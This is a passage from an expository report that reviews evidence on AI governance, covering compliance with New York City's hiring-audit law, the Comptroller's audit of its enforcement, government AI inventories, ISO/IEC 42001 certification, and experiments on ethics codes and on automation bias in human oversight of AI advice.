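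The best-known check on compliance came five months after enforcement began. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit report and a notice to applicants. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

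| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which may have raised the 5% rate.

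Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude from these figures that 95% of employers are breaking the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, it may not use such a tool, or it may have sent its notice by email. It may also have posted its audit where the students did not look, or decided that the law does not cover its software.

The last possibility matters most, because the definition depends on how an employer uses a tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies use the same software to rank the same applicants. The one that counts the ranking as half of its decision and an interview as a quarter needs an audit, while the one that gives the ranking and the interview equal weight doesn't. An outsider cannot see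 the difference, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's view. A missing document therefore proves neither compliance nor violation, a situation the researchers call *null compliance*.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because no law makes employers measure the bias of the people who read applications instead.

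Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers have reason not to publish low ones. A low ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and its lawyers may consider a fine from the city the smaller risk. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, for reasons that are not publicly known.

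Selective posting could produce such figures even if many of the tools had low ratios. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit of one tool, and 40 of the tools have low ratios. If only 2 of the employers with low ratios post their reports and the other 60 employers all do, a reader will find 2 tools with low ratios among 62, or 3%. The audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios, because the rules let auditors skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

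The law was supposed to help applicants choose where to apply, but the students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. None of the reports explained its tables well enough to guide a decision. An applicant who found a notice could ask for a different assessment, but the employer had to offer one only if another law required it, for example because of a disability.

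More audits have appeared since. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) counts 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. This is still a small number for New York City, but no one can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers use covered tools. The counts also don't measure whether hiring became fairer. Measuring that would require selection rates from before July 2023, which employers had no duty to publish, and figures for similar employers outside the city.

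### The audit of the enforcer

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

DCWP had waited for complaints and received two in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one of those calls, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. Even if every call had reached the department, it might have received few complaints, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

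DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence and the data. The gap casts doubt on DCWP's review, but the violations are only potential, and one company may account for several.

The choice of companies may be a bigger weakness. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that all 32 came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. DCWP therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply and missed those that had posted nothing. Wright's team had thought DCWP lacked the power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used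 it.

The department had never wanted to regulate AI. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department seldom asked it to. Abbott and his co-authors expect regulators to use intermediaries with expertise the regulators lack. Here the city gave enforcement to a department without that expertise and left the technical judgment to auditors whom nobody checked.

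DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to find out why so few people complained, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. This left the main problem in place, because an employer that posts nothing and attracts no complaint would still go unnoticed.

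### A new commissioner, and different laws elsewhere

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026, a month after the audit, and has been much more aggressive about enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early action against delivery apps, employment agencies and hidden hotel fees, but no case under Local Law 144. By November the department had more money and staff and a new analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, so the threat of enforcement may already be having some effect.

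New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office with its own online portal for complaints about AI.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes how other states have kept different parts of the fairness principle. Unlike New York's law, Illinois's regulates the result. Since January 2026, it has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, the part closest to the OECD's duty to help people challenge an outcome. Connecticut courts may still consider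 anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, but Edelman's work suggests they may come to accept the existence of a test without looking closely at its results.

### Government agencies and their inventories

Researchers who study government agencies avoid one of the problems in New York, because presidential orders and statutes usually make clear which agencies must comply. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) of Stanford University checked how far the US government had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act. Using public sources, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies had published no inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it, so the study may undercount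 compliance, except where the requirement was to publish something, as with the inventories.

Later checks found more inventories, but not all were reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them (*Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, 2023). GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies had reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Agencies were using more AI, but some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

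Since then, the federal rules have focused more on what agencies do with their riskiest systems. The OMB memorandum of April 2025 gave agencies a year to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. This is a stronger duty than publishing a list, but the agency itself decides whether a system counts as high-impact, much as an employer in New York decides whether its software is covered.

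Without an inventory, an agency may not know whether it has an AI system, and it can then hardly follow a rule about one. New York State had this problem. Its Comptroller audited the state's offices for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport for the period from January 2019 to November 2024. Uses of AI in state government included monitoring prisoners' phone calls, according to Government Technology. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the auditors found agencies interpreting a brief state policy for themselves and unsure which of their tools counted as AI.

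New York City has an inventory, but it relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office responded to another of the Comptroller's audits by noting that its latest list had a record number of tools.

In 2024 the British government made its national register of algorithmic tools compulsory for central departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register held only 33 records that January. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 public bodies said they were using AI, many of them for more than one purpose. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the survey included bodies outside the compulsory scheme and not every AI tool needs a record. Finding out how many records are missing would require searching departments' contracts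 and software for tools that should be on the register.

### What a certificate for AI management covers

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 avoids some of these problems, because an outside auditor sees internal documents that students and journalists cannot. The audit normally has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the organisation's policies, risk assessments and statement of applicability to decide whether it is ready for the second stage. The auditor then interviews staff and examines samples of records to see whether people follow those documents. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

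Suppose the company that sells housing software to a city applies for a certificate. The auditor might choose one recent update and ask for its impact assessment, test results and approval. If the company released the update without the assessment its own procedure requires, the auditor will record a failure, which the company must correct. If the assessment found that the software ranks disabled applicants too low and a manager accepted that risk, the auditor can check that the manager had the authority to do so. The auditor does not rerun the rankings or set a limit on how much lower disabled applicants may rank.

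Auditing an organisation well against ISO/IEC 42001 requires knowledge of both AI and management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates, including requirements on auditors' competence and the time an audit needs. This should make it harder to sell certificates based on brief audits by people with no AI experience, but it does not extend the audit beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

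The number of certificates is a poor measure of the standard's effect. A large company can certify a single department, and a company that has always been careful can be certified without changing much. Buyers should therefore read the scope on a certificate before relying on it.

### Lessons from older management standards

Older management standards have existed long enough for researchers to compare certified organisations with others. ISO 14001, on environmental management, offers the best evidence because American factories have to report many of their emissions. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 plants and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more. The standard sets no emission limits, so the finding is good evidence that requiring a process can improve results.

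Certified plants also differ in how thoroughly they follow the standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that plants that followed ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than certified plants that followed it superficially. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) used interviews to study nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the adoption was ceremonial. Such interviews can show how certification becomes decoupled from practice, but not how often this happens.

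Comparisons of this kind cannot easily show what certification causes, because companies choose whether to seek it. A new, environmentally minded manager might apply for a certificate and cut a plant's emissions in the same year, but would have cut them anyway. Potoski and Prakash adjusted statistically for such differences, but their methods depend on assumptions about why plants join. Tracking the same plants before and after certification helps, though it cannot rule out the effect of a new manager.

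The evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is weaker. Companies often keep security failures quiet, so researchers have tended to study outcomes that are easier to observe. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no significant effect on companies' financial performance, but that does not show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. A study of AI like Potoski and Prakash's would have no equivalent of their emissions data, because no public register records how often hiring or housing software treats people wrongly.

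The strongest evidence on auditing comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. These factories were assigned an auditor at random instead of choosing one, and the auditor was paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

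Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The factories that changed systems were chosen at random, so their managers' attitudes are very unlikely to explain the difference. However, the researchers introduced the changes together, so the main result does not show how much each contributed.

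The Gujarat experiment concerned factory pollution, which an inspector can measure again to check an audit. Checking a fairness audit the same way would first require an agreed measure of fairness. But employers in New York and companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system.

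## Experiments: whether codes and oversight duties change decisions

Researchers have also used controlled experiments, like the one in Gujarat, to test two assumptions behind AI rules: that a code of ethics changes what developers decide, and that a person overseeing an AI system will correct its mistakes.

### The ACM code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) code around the time of its 2018 revision. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 experienced American developers to imagine starting as lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then answered 11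 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

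Knowing about the scandal was a better predictor of students' decisions. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the scandal changed their minds. The result fits Mittelstadt's point that the medical profession learned many of its duties from scandals.

The null result is limited because the comparison group also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment shows only that the code added little to a general reminder. The groups were also too small to detect moderate effects. On collecting user data, for example, 28% of students with the code and 44% of those without it chose the same option, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Participants read the code once, made hypothetical choices and faced no sanction. Earlier experiments on codes in other fields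 had mixed results, though *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies that found ethical guidelines ineffective on their own.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later test looked at software that engineers actually wrote. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers build algorithms to predict people's maths scores from job application data. Most did this as graded coursework and the rest as paid freelancers. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

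| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative training data | Less biased predictions |
| Unrepresentative data and a reminder about bias | More accurate predictions, but mainly because errors varied less |
| Unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

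About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' effort, because those who received it worked longer and responded more to performance incentives. This suggests that a rule about training data is more likely to reduce bias than a rule that developers should keep bias in mind, as long as someone checks the data.

### How human oversight became Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns the OECD's principle of human oversight into a duty on providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what the overseers must be able to do:

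- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Article 14 is much more specific than the OECD text. It names a psychological weakness, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But it mostly requires that the overseer be able to intervene. The provider must make it possible for the overseer to override a wrong result, but neither has a duty to ensure that the overseer notices the error.

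The word "effectively" keeps some of the original aim, but the Act doesn't say how effective oversight has to be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a threshold is hard to set when nobody has defined "safe enough", and fairness is even harder to define. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether someone overseeing hiring software must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness, a question the Act also defers. If the overseer can use a different one, two conscientious people could disagree about which results need correcting.

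Because the EU postponed the high-risk duties, the experiments so far test the assumptions behind Article 14 and not the provision itself.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one of the largest of these experiments (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

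About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" system ignored both. The researchers told the professionals who saw grades which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This gave them the kind of awareness that Article 14 calls for.

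They nevertheless followed the two systems equally often and rated them as equally fair. Even when a system strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

This was enough to change who got chosen. Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic one shifted choices towards men and away from Italians. The size of the shift towards men is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a switch to discrimination against women, but part of their full report describes only a weaker bias against men.

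The professionals also gained little from good advice. Lenders got back an average of 110 points per loan with the generic system and 109 without AI. Following the system's advice would have earned them 120. This probably exaggerates the value of the advice, because the researchers trained the system on the same pool of applicants and did not test it on new ones. Still, it shows that a person can reject a recommendation without making a better decision.

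In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. A recruiter with full authority to override a system may therefore let a biased result stand if it seems to suit the company.

Biased advice had a much stronger effect in another experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured applicants up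 to 90% of the time (reported in *BiasLab*, 2026). This result probably differs from the European one partly because equally qualified applicants gave participants little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

Human review can also make results fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, using a gender fairness ratio on which higher scores are better. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The candidates that recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters searching without AI scored 0.813. Combining AI recommendations with a manual search produced the fairest lists. Recruiters improved on the AI recommendations partly because their own choices were already fairer, and an employer cannot assume that this will be true of its own recruiters.

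### Wrong advice in medicine

Researchers can measure oversight more cleanly in medicine because many cases have a known correct answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

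| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These readers had the expertise and the freedom to disagree, two of the main things Articles 14 and 26 are meant to secure.

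*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors' diagnostic scores were on average 14 percentage points lower than the other doctors' after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

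The average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If scores in those cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Looking at the suggestions was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did. Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

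### Meeting the duty without achieving its purpose

Suppose a city's software ranks 1,000 applicants for social housing and gets 100 of them wrong. An official has completed the training, knows about automation bias and can change any ranking. The official corrects 30 of the wrong rankings but also changes 30 that were right.

The records now show 60 overrides, which looks like active oversight, but 100 applicants still have the wrong ranking. An official who approved everything would also have left 100 rankings wrong. In both cases the official has every ability listed in Article 14. An authority could argue that the oversight was not effective, but to prove it, the authority would have to know which rankings were wrong, and it cannot learn that from training certificates and a count of overrides.

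An auditor could learn more by copying the medical experiments. The city would mix in a few test applications with known errors, such as a missing disability or a wrong family size. The auditor would then count how many errors the official caught and how many correct rankings the official wrongly changed. This would let an outsider measure whether oversight is "effective", at least for errors of fact.

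### What improved decisions

The clearest improvements came from changing the data or the system people were given. Better training data reduced bias in Cowgill's experiment, and the fair system removed the gender preference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Both changes are mainly the developer's responsibility. Oversight is a poor substitute for fixing the system, but it is still needed because recruiters and lenders let their own preferences affect how they used the fair system's advice.

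Explanations have had more mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining a system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but the generic system still influenced them.

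Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the system's apparent ethnic bias. Participants' rates of wrongly denying parole to Black and white candidates differed least when they had the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants found the chart version harder to use.

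However, participants made a different number of decisions in each condition. With eight decisions, they saw only two people of each race who had not gone on to reoffend, so one mistake could create a gap of 50 percentage points. Even someone who tossed a coin for every decision would therefore show large gaps, and these would shrink as the number of decisions grew:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap reported | Average gap from tossing a coin |
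|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 39.6 points | 37.5 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 19.8 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 17.0 points | 19.6 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results. The coin-toss figures suggest that the unequal numbers did distort them, and that the chart may have had little effect. Giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition would settle both questions.

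The Joint Research Centre proposed clearer rules on when to override, regular feedback on results, and reviews of overrides to detect bias. These proposals respond directly to what the professionals asked for, but the experiment did not test them.

### From the experiment to the job

Participants in these experiments received far more wrong advice than a good system would normally give. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study and in half of those in the Pakistani trial's error group. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch, because an overseer who has seen hundreds of good recommendations has less reason to check the next one.

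People may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output. But the researchers did not plant errors in that output, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught them.

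The Joint Research Centre paid its participants by results, but none of them risked a job, a licence or a lawsuit. Real sanctions might make overseers more careful, although some lawyers have filed citations they never checked despite the risk of professional sanctions. Sanctions could also make overseers defer more to the software, if they expect a mistake to be easier to defend when the software made the same one.

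The experiments on overseers varied the advice or its presentation, but not the penalty for a wrong decision. An employer could test the effect of a penalty by telling a random half of its recruiters that someone will review their decisions and hold them responsible for errors, then planting the same errors in the advice everyone receives.
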